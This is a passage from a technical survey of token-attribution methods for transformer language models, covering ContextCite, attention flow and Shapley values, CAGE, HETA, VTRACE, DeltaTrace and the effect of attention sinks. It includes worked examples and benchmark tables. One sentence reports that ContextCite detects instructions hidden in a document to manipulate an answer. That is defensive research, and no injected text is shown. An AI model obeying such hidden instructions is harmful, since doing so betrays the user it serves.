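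The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, which works because an answer typically depends on just a few sentences. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need one run per sentence. Two sentences mattered, and removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects.

The good linear fit does not necessarily contradict Leemann and colleagues, because the conditions differ. Here the question and the special tokens stay in place, most sentences have little effect, and the method only has to be accurate for texts with about half the sentences missing. The fixed part of the prompt may also stabilise the attention weights, as BOS does in the toy model.

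Random removal also gives redundant text some credit. If either of two sentences is enough to change an output from 0 to 1, an unweighted linear fit to all four combinations gives each sentence a coefficient of ½, the same as its Shapley value. With more sentences, the two measures can differ because ContextCite samples every coalition with equal probability instead of using KernelSHAP's weights. The linear fit also cannot represent the redundancy itself, since it predicts 1.25 when both sentences are present and 0.25 when neither is.

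On summaries and questions, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and text similarity. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in a document to manipulate the answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95% of the time. Its main drawback is that every new answer needs its own set of runs. AT2 avoids this by learning once which attention heads predict the effects of removal.

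## Are attention flows really Shapley values?

Shapley values are slow to compute, even approximately. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that attention flow, which needs only the attention weights from a single run, gives Shapley values. If so, a score based on attention would satisfy all the Shapley axioms.

### Attention as a network of pipes

Abnar and Zuidema, who proposed attention flow alongside rollout, treat the model as a network of pipes. Each position has one node for the input and one for the output of each layer. Pipes connect each node to the nodes it attends to in the layer below. A pipe's capacity, the most it can carry, is the attention weight averaged over heads and mixed equally with the identity matrix, as in rollout. Whatever enters a node must leave it, except at the two ends of the network. A maximum-flow algorithm then finds the largest amount that can pass from an output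 position down to the input.

Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, whereas a path in a flow network can carry as much as its smallest capacity. If a path has two edges with weights of 0.5 and 0.8, rollout gives it 0.4, while in a flow network it can carry 0.5.

Suppose a two-layer encoder classifies the text "very funny". For simplicity, this example leaves out [SEP] and the residual connection. In the second layer, [CLS] attends to itself and to the position of "funny". In the first layer, [CLS] attends only to itself, and "funny" attends to both words.

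| Pipe | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Output [CLS] to middle [CLS] | 0.4 |
| Output [CLS] to middle "funny" | 0.6 |
| Middle [CLS] to input [CLS] | 1.0 |
| Middle "funny" to input "very" | 0.4 |
| Middle "funny" to input "funny" | 0.6 |

The two upper pipes can carry 1.0 together, and the lower pipes can carry all of it onward, so the maximum flow is 1.0. Of this, 0.4 must end at the input [CLS]. The other 0.6 reaches the middle node of "funny", whose two lower pipes can carry 1.0 in total. An algorithm that fills the pipe to "very" first gives "very" 0.4 and "funny" 0.2. One that fills the pipe to "funny" first gives "very" 0 and "funny" 0.6. Both are maximum flows, but they rank the words in opposite orders.

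Abnar and Zuidema avoid this problem by computing a separate maximum flow for each input token, which gives [CLS] 0.4, "very" 0.4 and "funny" 0.6. These scores are well defined because the size of a maximum flow is unique even when several routes achieve it. However, they add up to 1.4, which is more than the 1.0 that can pass through the network at once.

On the verb agreement task, attention flow had a rank correlation of 0.61 with gradient scores, compared with 0.54 for rollout. Attention flow is much slower than rollout on long texts. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by 16 for attention flow and by 4 for rollout. *FlowPrune* speeds up the attention flow calculation by removing parts of the network.

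### The argument for Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky first argue that attention weights cannot be Shapley values. Shapley values add up to the payoff, so the payoff would have to be the total attention, and each token's value the attention it receives. But the attention weights from each position sum to 1, so adding a position to a coalition always adds 1 to the total. Every position that attends to others should therefore have a value of 1, which contradicts the unequal attention that the weights are supposed to explain. They say a similar proof rules out rollout.

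To compare leave-one-out with Shapley values, they split a token's Shapley value into two parts. The orders in which the token joins last contribute its leave-one-out score divided by n, and all other orders contribute the rest. They conclude that if the rest is not zero, the Shapley value cannot equal the leave-one-out score.

Attention flow is supposed to escape these problems under three conditions. The players must all come from the same layer, the payoff must be the total flow through the players in a coalition, and the flow must be computed only once, with all players present. Blocking a player then removes only the flow through that player. A player with a flow of 0.2 adds 0.2 to the payoff of every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value, which is its average contribution, is also 0.2. This argument fails for players from different layers, because the same flow would pass through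 several of them and count more than once.

In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) objected that tokens in the same layer can still compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In the example, "very" and "funny" share the pipe of capacity 0.6 between the output [CLS] and the middle node of "funny". If one recomputes the flow for each coalition, "very" alone can carry 0.4 and "funny" alone 0.6, but together they carry only 0.6. "Very" therefore adds 0.4 if it joins first and nothing if it joins after "funny", so its Shapley value is 0.2, while that of "funny" is 0.4. This game accounts for the competition, but it no longer saves computation because it needs a new maximum flow for every coalition.

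Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. They acknowledge that these flows are Shapley values only in a "trivial" sense.

### Making the flow unique

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, raised a different objection to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument. If a network has several maximum flows, the scores depend on which one the algorithm finds. To see how often this occurs, they built each network twice, with the connections running in opposite directions. The total flow was the same both times, but the individual flows differed for every combination of text length and depth they tried, and the token scores differed for every sentence they tested.

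Each maximum flow defines its own payoff, and the flow's scores are the Shapley values of that payoff. But the model's attention weights do not determine which payoff to use.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht solve this with a log barrier, a term that penalises flows close to the limits of a pipe. Their method maximises

total flow + μ × Σₑ [log fₑ + log(uₑ − fₑ)]

where fₑ is the flow in pipe e, uₑ is its capacity and μ is a small positive number. The logarithms fall towards minus infinity as a pipe becomes empty or full, which pushes the solution away from both extremes. The expression has only one maximum, so the two versions of a network now give the same scores.

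The table shows what the different approaches give for "very funny". The log-barrier scores are those for a very small μ.

| Method | [CLS] | "very" | "funny" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, filling "very" first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Maximum flow, filling "funny" first | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Separate maximum flow for each token | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Log barrier | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
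| Rollout without the residual connection | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values with recomputed flows | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The log-barrier scores are unique, but they differ from the Shapley values of the game in which tokens compete for capacity. They also depend on how one draws the network. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht connect every input token to a common endpoint through a pipe with plenty of capacity. Adding such pipes to the example does not restrict the flow, but it adds logarithms to the sum, which changes the scores for "very" and "funny" to 0.25 and 0.35.

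### Any list of scores is a Shapley value

The log barrier does not address a deeper problem. Once the flow is fixed, a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' flows. In such an additive game, each token contributes the same amount whichever tokens joined before it, so averaging over all the orders gives that same amount.

Any list of numbers can be the Shapley values of an additive game. For example, if the payoff is the number of letters in a coalition, "very" has a Shapley value of 4 and "funny" a value of 5. These scores add up to the full payoff of 9 and satisfy all four axioms, but they contain no information about the classifier.

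Attention weights can also be Shapley values in this sense if we define a coalition's payoff as the total attention its tokens receive in the full run. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky exclude this payoff in their proof for attention weights by redistributing an absent token's attention among the remaining tokens, but they do not redistribute anything in their proof for flows.

Their result for leave-one-out also fails for additive games, including their own flow game. Removing a token from the full set lowers the payoff by exactly what the token adds to any other coalition, so its leave-one-out score equals its Shapley value. The error is in the last step of the proof, which assumes that the two scores can be equal only if the orders in which the token does not join last contribute zero. Those orders actually need to contribute (n − 1)/n of the leave-one-out score. For payoffs based on a model's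 output, though, the two scores usually differ, as they did for BOS in the toy review.

The theorem therefore establishes that attention flows divide up the total flow, but it does not connect that total to the prediction. If the flow starts at a single position, such as [CLS], the total is always exactly 1, whether the classifier is 99% sure or guessing, so it cannot reflect the model's confidence as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest. The weights leaving that position sum to 1, and the lower layers can always carry all of that flow because every node's outgoing weights also sum to 1.

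An example from Metzger and colleagues shows that attention flow can be low for a token that strongly affects the prediction. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer", and it assigned a 0.8% probability to positive sentiment. Adding a smiling emoji raised this to 58.5%. Yet "killer" still had the largest flow of any ordinary token, and the emoji had little. Some heads sent their full flow to the emoji, but averaging over heads hid this.

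Covert, Kim and Lee object in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* that attention flow treats each input's influence as strictly additive and so cannot represent interactions. They instead define a coalition's payoff as the model's prediction when given only the inputs in that coalition. With that payoff, whether a token matters can depend on which other tokens are present. For example, "funny" may matter only when "hilarious" is absent. Averaging over coalitions is useful only when contributions vary in this way.

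The theorem also does not explain why a model chose one class rather than another. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that if a model has several outputs, scores that satisfy the Shapley axioms must treat each output separately. Plain attention flow gives the same scores for "positive" and "negative" because the attention weights do not depend on the class being explained. Biccari and colleagues conclude that attention describes how information moves inside a model, while Shapley values divide credit for its output.

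Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also infer from the null player axiom that if a token has some flow in one layer and none in the next, the model has already extracted all the token's information about the label. But a maximum flow can leave a usable pipe empty. In the example, one maximum flow gives "very" a score of zero, although its pipe could have carried 0.4.

### How sinks change the flow

Metzger and colleagues extended attention flow to decoders. The flow starts at the position that predicts the next token. For encoder-decoder models, they also connected the encoder's final nodes to every layer of the decoder.

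An attention sink has wide pipes leading to it from almost every position, which leaves only narrow pipes for the words. The three-token decoder in which rollout drifted to BOS shows the effect. With the same weights in every layer, and half of each node's capacity reserved for the residual connection, the separate maximum flows from the last position are as follows:

| Layers | BOS | "dull" | "funny" |
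|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 23 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

BOS reaches the highest possible score after three layers, because every layer adds pipes into BOS and none from BOS to other positions. The score for "funny" does not fade as it does in rollout, since the pipes from its position to itself can carry 0.575 through any number of layers. The score for "dull" grows because each layer adds another narrow pipe towards it. By layer 23, the two words are tied, although the last position gives "funny" three times as much attention as "dull". Abnar and Zuidema also observed that attention flow spreads scores across the most attended tokens and does not distinguish sharply between them.

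Using a single maximum flow for all tokens does not help. When this decoder has three or more layers, different maximum flows can give BOS any value from 0.40 to 1.00.

Metzger and colleagues knew that a token's position would affect its flow. They required all tokens to get equal scores when all attention weights were equal, so they divided the flows by a correction factor. However, their published formula for this factor is 1 + (N − (n − m)) − m, where N is the number of tokens, n is the position of the predicted token and m is the position of the input token. The two *m*s cancel, so the divisor is the same for every input token and cannot change how the tokens rank.

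In their tests, the first token had the largest flow regardless of the text, both in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit. In one DialoGPT example, "The" had more than twice the flow of any other token. They suggested that DialoGPT might favour first tokens because many Reddit comments are very short. An attention sink seems a more likely cause, especially since GPT-2 showed the same pattern.

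Flows can still pick out relevant tokens. Metzger and colleagues trained an encoder–decoder model to find values that make a logical formula true. In "b or (a and not a)", only b matters. The tokens for a had much less flow than b, even when the two halves of the formula changed places.

### Generalized Attention Flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's method, Generalized Attention Flow, can also make the capacities depend on the prediction. It has three versions, each averaged over heads:

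| Version | Capacity of a pipe |
|---|---|
| AF | Attention weight |
| GF | Gradient of the class's output with respect to the attention weight, with negative values set to zero |
| AGF | Attention weight times that gradient, with negative values set to zero |

AGF uses the same products as Grad-SAM for its edge capacities, which reduces the capacity of edges to an attention sink that has little effect on the output. In the toy review, the capacity of the edge to BOS falls from 0.80 to 0.08, while that of the edge to "funny" rises from 0.15 to 0.30.

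Azarkhalili and Libbrecht start the flow at every position in the last layer, although a BERT classifier reads only [CLS]. Plain attention flow therefore counts paths from positions the classifier ignores. Using gradients also corrects this: the last-layer attention weights of those positions have zero gradients, so GF and AGF exclude these paths.

They tested the method on BERT classifiers for five datasets, masking 10% to 90% of the tokens in order of their scores. These are the AOPC values, where higher is better. PartialLRP is an early version of LRP for Transformers.

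| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| PartialLRP | 0.371 | 0.323 | 0.443 | 0.384 | 0.356 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.399 | 0.355 | 0.411 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| AttCAT | 0.405 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.387 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.382 | 0.367 | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.351 |
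| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| AF | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| GF | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| AGF | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

AGF has the highest AOPC on four of the five datasets, but its lead is large only on the long film reviews in IMDB. On Amazon reviews and news articles, it beats Integrated Gradients by 0.005. On Yelp, PartialLRP and AttCAT do better. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute this to slang and typing errors in the reviews, but did not test that explanation.

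AGF does less well on another of their measures, the classifier's F1 score after masking the top-ranked tokens, where a lower score means a better ranking. By this measure it is not the best method on any dataset, but it comes within 0.01 of the best on SST-2 and IMDB. Chefer and colleagues' method does best on Yelp and Amazon.

Plain attention flow (AF) is mediocre, and on IMDB it has the lowest AOPC of all 14 methods in the study. AF, GF and AGF all use the log barrier and satisfy the same Shapley theorem, so the theorem cannot explain AGF's advantage over AF. Most of that advantage seems to come from the gradients. The flow calculation's contribution is less clear, because the study did not test multiplying the same gradient-weighted matrices across layers, as rollout would, or running AGF without the barrier.

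The same group has since replaced maximum flow with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the nodes of a network by their links. *PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) still builds the network from attention weights and their gradients, and reports its largest gains on long texts.

### Other payoffs built from attention

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, by Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, defines payoffs from attention without computing a flow. It starts from Grad-SAM's products of attention weights and positive gradients, averaged over layers and heads. Let Mᵢⱼ be this average for the attention that token i gives to token j. Only ordinary tokens are players in the paper's games.

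Their simplest payoff is the total attention that [CLS] gives to the tokens in a coalition. This game is additive, and they acknowledge that its Shapley values are just the original attention scores.

Another payoff ignores [CLS] and adds up the attention between ordinary tokens. Here a token's contribution does depend on which others are present. A coalition of one token has the payoff Mᵢᵢ, and a larger coalition has the sum of Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ over all its pairs. The Shapley value splits each pair's payoff equally:

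φᵢ = ½ × Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ + Mⱼᵢ) + (Mᵢᵢ − average Mⱼⱼ) / n

where j runs over all the other tokens. If "very" and "funny" have a joint payoff of 0.6 and no attention to themselves, each scores 0.3. The game represents interactions between tokens, but these are interactions in the attention weights, which need not match those in the prediction.

The same formula works for a variant that uses the larger of Mᵢⱼ and Mⱼᵢ for each pair, because the larger of the two is still one fixed number per pair. Eggen and colleagues say instead that no such formula exists for this variant, and they estimate its Shapley values by sampling coalitions.

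They compared the methods on BERT classifiers using comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

| Payoff | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention between ordinary tokens | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.051 |
| Attention from [CLS], with gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| Attention between ordinary tokens, with gradients | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
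| Model's output (SHAP) | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The additive [CLS] game does better than the game with interactions on every dataset, with or without gradients. With gradients, it roughly matches SHAP on SST-2 and beats it on IMDB, while needing only one forward and one backward pass. SHAP does better on AG News, and on all three datasets when the test keeps only the top-ranked tokens. The [CLS] scores are therefore useful for ranking tokens and take little compute, but they would be the same without the Shapley calculation.

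Sinks affect these two payoffs differently. The [CLS] payoff excludes attention from [CLS] to itself and to [SEP], but includes its attention to the words. The payoff between ordinary tokens also excludes attention from words to [SEP], which is often a large share of their attention. Full stops and commas remain players in both cases, so they can still receive credit as sinks.

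## How is a long generated answer attributed to its prompt?

A language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes, whereas a classifier makes only one. Each prediction depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. If the model works through a problem before answering, the final number may depend mainly on the line just above it, so a direct score gives most of the credit to the model's own text. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this and slowness on long answers as common failings of attribution tools built for short ones.

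A fact in the prompt can affect the answer by two routes. First, within a single run, attention can carry the fact into the vectors at the reasoning positions and from there to the answer. Methods that trace or differentiate the whole model already include this route. Second, the fact can change which words the model writes, and those words then affect the answer. Suppose a prompt includes the fact that a box holds 12 eggs, and the model writes "3 boxes hold 36 eggs" before answering "36". Masking the 12 but keeping that sentence may barely change the probability of the answer, because the model can copy the 36.

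### A table of tokens against tokens

To recover the second route, one can compute scores for every generated token and not just for the answer. The result is a table with a row for each generated token and a column for each earlier token, whether the user or the model wrote it. For the egg problem, with sentences in place of tokens, it might look like this:

| | Fact | Question | Reasoning step |
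|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

In the answer's row, the question gets three times as much direct credit as the fact (0.15 against 0.05), but the reasoning step gets 0.80. Of the step's own credit, 0.90 goes to the fact and 0.10 to the question. Passing the step's 0.80 back in those proportions gives the fact a total of 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 and the question 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.23, so all the credit is now assigned to the prompt.

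For longer chains, let A be the table with a row of zeros added for each prompt token. The sum over all paths is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A² covers paths with two links, A³ covers paths with three, and so on. The sum ends because no token can influence an earlier one.

Multiplying along a path makes sense here because the entries are shares, so each row must sum to 1 and have no negative entries. If the entries were drops in log-probability, such as 9 and 8, their product of 72 would not measure a drop in log-probability, and longer paths could produce enormous numbers. Negative entries would also let positive and negative paths cancel, which hides real influence. Two negative entries multiply to a positive one, but that may be correct, since a sentence that weakens a misleading step helps the answer.

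Dividing each row by its sum also hides how strongly a token depended on its inputs. Raw scores of 0.009 and 0.001 become 0.90 and 0.10, just as 9 and 1 would.

The arithmetic resembles rollout, with generated tokens in place of layers. Every prompt token is an absorbing state here, so BOS has no built-in advantage over the others, though it gains one if the underlying scores favour it. If each step assigns 0.1 of its credit to BOS and 0.9 to the previous step, a fact ten links from the answer receives only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the credit, and BOS gets the rest.

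### CAGE

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) turned this idea into a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE sets negative scores to zero, divides each row by its sum and adds up all the paths. The initial scores can come from any attribution method, and Walker and Ewetz tried five. Perturbation replaces a sentence with end-of-text tokens and measures the drop in log-probability. Context length probing makes the same replacement but measures the change in probabilities across the whole vocabulary. ReAGent replaces text with another model's suggestions. The other two are Integrated Gradients and the product of Integrated Gradients with attention.

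They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, and three datasets. One contains word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, one requires combining facts from several passages, and in the third the output repeats three of nine claims from the prompt. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on the word problems:

| Initial scores | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion, direct | Deletion, CAGE |
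|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.429 | 0.412 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.429 | 0.409 |
| Context length probing | 0.441 | 0.502 | 0.238 | 0.222 |
| ReAGent | 0.309 | 0.472 | 0.277 | 0.218 |
| Perturbation | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.285 | 0.221 |

Coverage measures how many of the relevant sentences get a reasonable share of the credit, so higher is better. Deletion measures the area under the probability curve as the top-ranked sentences are removed, so lower is better. Across all models and datasets, CAGE beat direct scores in all 120 comparisons on two deletion measures and in 17 of 20 on coverage. The choice of initial scores matters at least as much. Context length probing without CAGE has slightly better coverage than perturbation with it, and Integrated Gradients does badly with or without CAGE.

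The coverage results are weaker evidence than the deletion results. A relevant sentence counts as covered if its share is between half and one and a half times an even split among the relevant sentences. Giving every sentence in the prompt the same score therefore achieves perfect coverage, as long as irrelevant sentences don't outnumber relevant ones. The paper's main example meets this condition because relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate, starting with a relevant one. Chaining tends to spread credit over more sentences, so it could improve coverage even if the paths were wrong.

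Walker and Ewetz also tested the sign and normalisation assumptions, using 100 questions and Qwen 3 8B. With perturbation, the deletion score was 0.241 for direct scores and 0.186 for CAGE. CAGE's score rose to 0.212 when the rows were not divided by their sums, and to 0.214 when negative scores were also kept. The assumptions clearly help with perturbation but make little difference with attention × Integrated Gradients, where CAGE and the two relaxed versions scored 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354. Walker and Ewetz nonetheless conclude that relaxing either assumption consistently makes the results worse.

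### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, put more work into each row of the table and don't chain the rows. For a given target token, HETA scores each earlier token i as

score of token i = Mᵢ × (β Sᵢ + γ Kᵢ)

Mᵢ, the attention–value flow, combines rollout paths that end at the target with the length of the token's value vector, and it sums to 1 over all tokens. Sᵢ is a second-order sensitivity, based on how quickly the gradient of the target's log-probability changes with the token's embedding. Kᵢ measures the effect of masking as the difference between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the token. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the main experiments. All three parts are non-negative, so a score can't show that a token counted against the output.

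Pramanik and colleagues added the second-order term because a gradient can be zero where an input still matters. Their example is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the point (0, 0), but the second derivatives are also zero there, so the new term would not detect the influence either. Their estimate also covers only the curvature within a token's own embedding. For the product x₁x₂, it would be zero for both inputs even though they interact.

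The HETA paper tests the method on four decoders with 3 to 70 billion parameters, mostly explaining a single target token. One experiment uses GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, on texts that place distracting sentences between related words. HETA scored 10.3 on a measure called Soft-NC, and the next best method scored 2.05. A standard deletion test on the same model and data gave a much smaller lead, with an AOPC of 0.60 for HETA, 0.59 for a method called GiLOT and 0.53 for rollout. A third measure subtracts the share of credit on an irrelevant passage from the share on a relevant one. This difference cannot exceed 1, yet the paper reports 4.80 for HETA, so it is unclear how to interpret these scores.

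For an answer with several tokens, HETA adds up the scores from each token's row. Its flow term follows paths through the vectors at generated positions, so it includes the prompt's influence through attention but not through the choice of words.

### Tracing evidence through vision-language reasoning

The problem is similar when a model reasons about a picture. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an officer's cap supports the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct scores ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

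Their method, VTRACE, fills the table from attention. For each pair of positions, it takes the vector that the earlier position contributes to the later one, subtracts the average for its type (image or text), and measures how well the result aligns with the attention block's total output at the later position. It weights this alignment by attention, sets negative values to zero and averages over layers. It then adds up all the paths, as CAGE does, but divides the whole table by its largest entry instead of each row by its sum.

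This preserves the difference between strong and weak rows, but the totals can grow with distance. Suppose every pair has a score of 0.01. A token separated from the answer by 500 others then has a total of 0.01 × 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.45, because so many paths connect them. VTRACE multiplies each token's outgoing total by one plus its incoming total. When all scores are equal, this exactly cancels the advantage of early tokens. However, it also credits a token for information that only passes through it.

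Finally, VTRACE divides the attribution between image and text using a two-player Shapley value. If masking the image lowers the response's log-probability by 2, masking the question lowers it by 3, and masking both lowers it by 6, the image gets ½ × (2 + 6 − 3) = 2.5 and the question gets 3.5. VTRACE then rescales the patch scores so that the image has 2.5/6, or about 42%, of the total.

Yuan and colleagues tested it on six sets of visual questions, mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B. They removed or restored image and question tokens in order of their scores and measured the likelihood of the model's original response. Averaging over the six sets gives:

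| Method | Restoring tokens (higher is better) | Removing tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Rollout | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| HETA | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Information flow routes | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| AttnLRP | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| FlashTrace | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| VTRACE | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Pan and colleagues proposed FlashTrace, which treats important reasoning tokens as new targets and traces them back in turn, for a limited number of steps. VTRACE also did best in most tests on three other models. Chaining accounts for much of its lead. Without chaining, the score for restoring tokens fell from 0.61 to 0.47 and the score for removing them rose from 0.19 to 0.27. Balancing image and text made a difference of only about 0.01 in each test.

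Direct scores in this table are very local. On average, 58% of a generated token's credit went to the 20 tokens before it, and only 0.7% of the answer's credit went to the image. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan et al.) likewise found that the early layers of reasoning models focus too much on the current step. Adding up all paths raised the image's share to 8.5%. Part of the increase may be because the image comes before the question in these prompts, so more paths lead from it to the answer. But longer paths also improved the ranking of image patches, which suggests these paths carry real information.

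### Treating the whole response as one target

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids chaining by explaining the reasoning and the answer together. It adds up the log-probabilities of all response tokens, then replaces the chosen prompt tokens with end-of-text tokens and measures how much the sum changes. In the egg problem, replacing the 12 would make "3 boxes hold 36 eggs" less likely, so the 12 gets credit even if the probability of the final "36" barely changes.

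DeltaTrace divides this change among the prompt tokens in one backward pass. It uses the average slope between the masked and original runs, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at the actual input. This handles saturation, as Integrated Gradients does, but without computing gradients at many steps along a line. The token scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured change in log-probability.

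DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. On competition-style maths problems it scored 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace (lower is better). But its scores cover the whole response, so a word that affects a long digression can outrank one that affects only the answer. The response also stays fixed in both runs, as it does in VTRACE's tests, so neither method can show what the model would have written instead.

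### Markers, punctuation and sentence averages

When a method adds up scores over the output, the full stops, line breaks and end-of-turn marker count as targets too. Suppose the output is "36", a full stop and an end-of-turn marker. CAGE gives the prompt a total of 1 for each output token, so two thirds of the combined credit explains the full stop and the marker. In DeltaTrace, an output token counts only as much as its log-probability changes. If masking lowers the probability of "36" from 0.9 to 0.1 and that of the marker from 0.999 to 0.99, the changes are 2.2 and 0.009.

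Later tokens can also be attributed to generated markers, such as a full stop or a delimiter that closes the reasoning. A marker may receive a high score because its vector summarises the preceding text. But if the initial scores explain each token's prediction, the marker's own row shows why the model generated it, which may have little to do with what its vector contains. Chaining then passes the marker's credit to the wrong words. VTRACE is less exposed to this problem because its rows describe what each position gathers from earlier ones.

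CAGE's published tests work with sentences. To score one sentence against another, the method averages the scores of every token pair between them, except with perturbation, which can replace a whole sentence at once. Averaging makes sinks harder to see but doesn't remove their effect. Suppose a sentence has nine words with scores of 0.02 and a full stop with a score of 0.50. Its average is 0.068, so it outranks a four-token sentence in which every token scores 0.06. Without the full stop, its average would be 0.02. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out in an average. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* addresses this by recording both the strength of a segment's scores and how consistently they have the same sign.

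| Method | Special tokens in the prompt | Special tokens and punctuation in the output |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | The paper does not discuss BOS or chat markers | It does not discuss reasoning delimiters, and sentence averages include punctuation |
| HETA | The algorithm scores every earlier position, with no exception for BOS | Each one counts if it is part of the chosen span |
| VTRACE | The final ranking and deletion tests leave out chat markers, but the algorithm does not remove them from the paths | They remain both sources and targets |
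| DeltaTrace | Any token that stays fixed gets zero | The end-of-text token is a target, and no output token gets a score |

HETA's treatment of BOS could be a problem in a model that depends on BOS. Rollout paths tend to lead to BOS, so the flow term may be large, and masking BOS can disrupt every prediction, so the masking term may be large too. The short value vector of BOS reduces the flow term but not the effect of masking.

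## What should be done with the credit that lands on special tokens?

BOS dominates attention maps because heads give it large weights, although those weights multiply a short value vector. The problem persists even with methods that take the value vectors into account.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds the MLP neurons behind an output and describes in words what groups of them do. To explain why a neuron fires, the system divides its activation among the input tokens with a version of LRP. Like CP-LRP, this version holds the attention weights constant, so BOS gets credit only for what its vectors supply. Arora and colleagues sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and applied the method to the texts on which each neuron fired most strongly. In the later layers, most of the credit went to BOS.

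They suspect attention sinks are the cause, because a neuron in a late layer depends on attention for information from distant words. The arithmetic of LRP probably contributes too, because credit that reaches the first position of a decoder cannot leave it, and a late neuron has more layers below it in which credit can reach that position.

Arras and colleagues saw something similar in heatmaps for Llama 3.2 1B. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, so the verb's subject was the relevant evidence. On the five sentences where the model preferred the correct form most strongly, AttnLRP's scores were concentrated on the subject, while ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and BOS.

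BOS may also help explain a puzzling difference between two models. In GPT-2 Small, CP-LRP placed 37% of its positive credit on the subject and AttnLRP placed 32%. In Llama 3.2 1B, CP-LRP's share was 22% and AttnLRP's was 39%. ALTI-Logit, which like CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant, fell from 34% to 29%. The Llama inputs were typically one token longer, as one would expect if only they began with BOS. Of the three methods, only AttnLRP can offset BOS's direct contributions with negative credit. But the two models differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation.

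### Dropping, separating or subtracting

Suppose a method divides a logit of 10 among three tokens, giving 6 to BOS, 3 to word A and 1 to word B. A rival output has a logit of 7, with scores of 5.5, 0.5 and 1. Someone who wants to show these results could do any of the following:

| Treatment | BOS | A | B | What the numbers add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the scores alone | 6 | 3 | 1 | The logit, 10 |
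| Drop BOS and rescale | | 75% | 25% | All the credit on words |
| Show BOS on a separate line | 60% | 30% | 10% | The whole logit |
| Treat an average BOS score of 5.8 as a constant | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | The logit minus 5.8, or 4.2 |
| Subtract the rival's scores | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | The difference between the logits, 3 |

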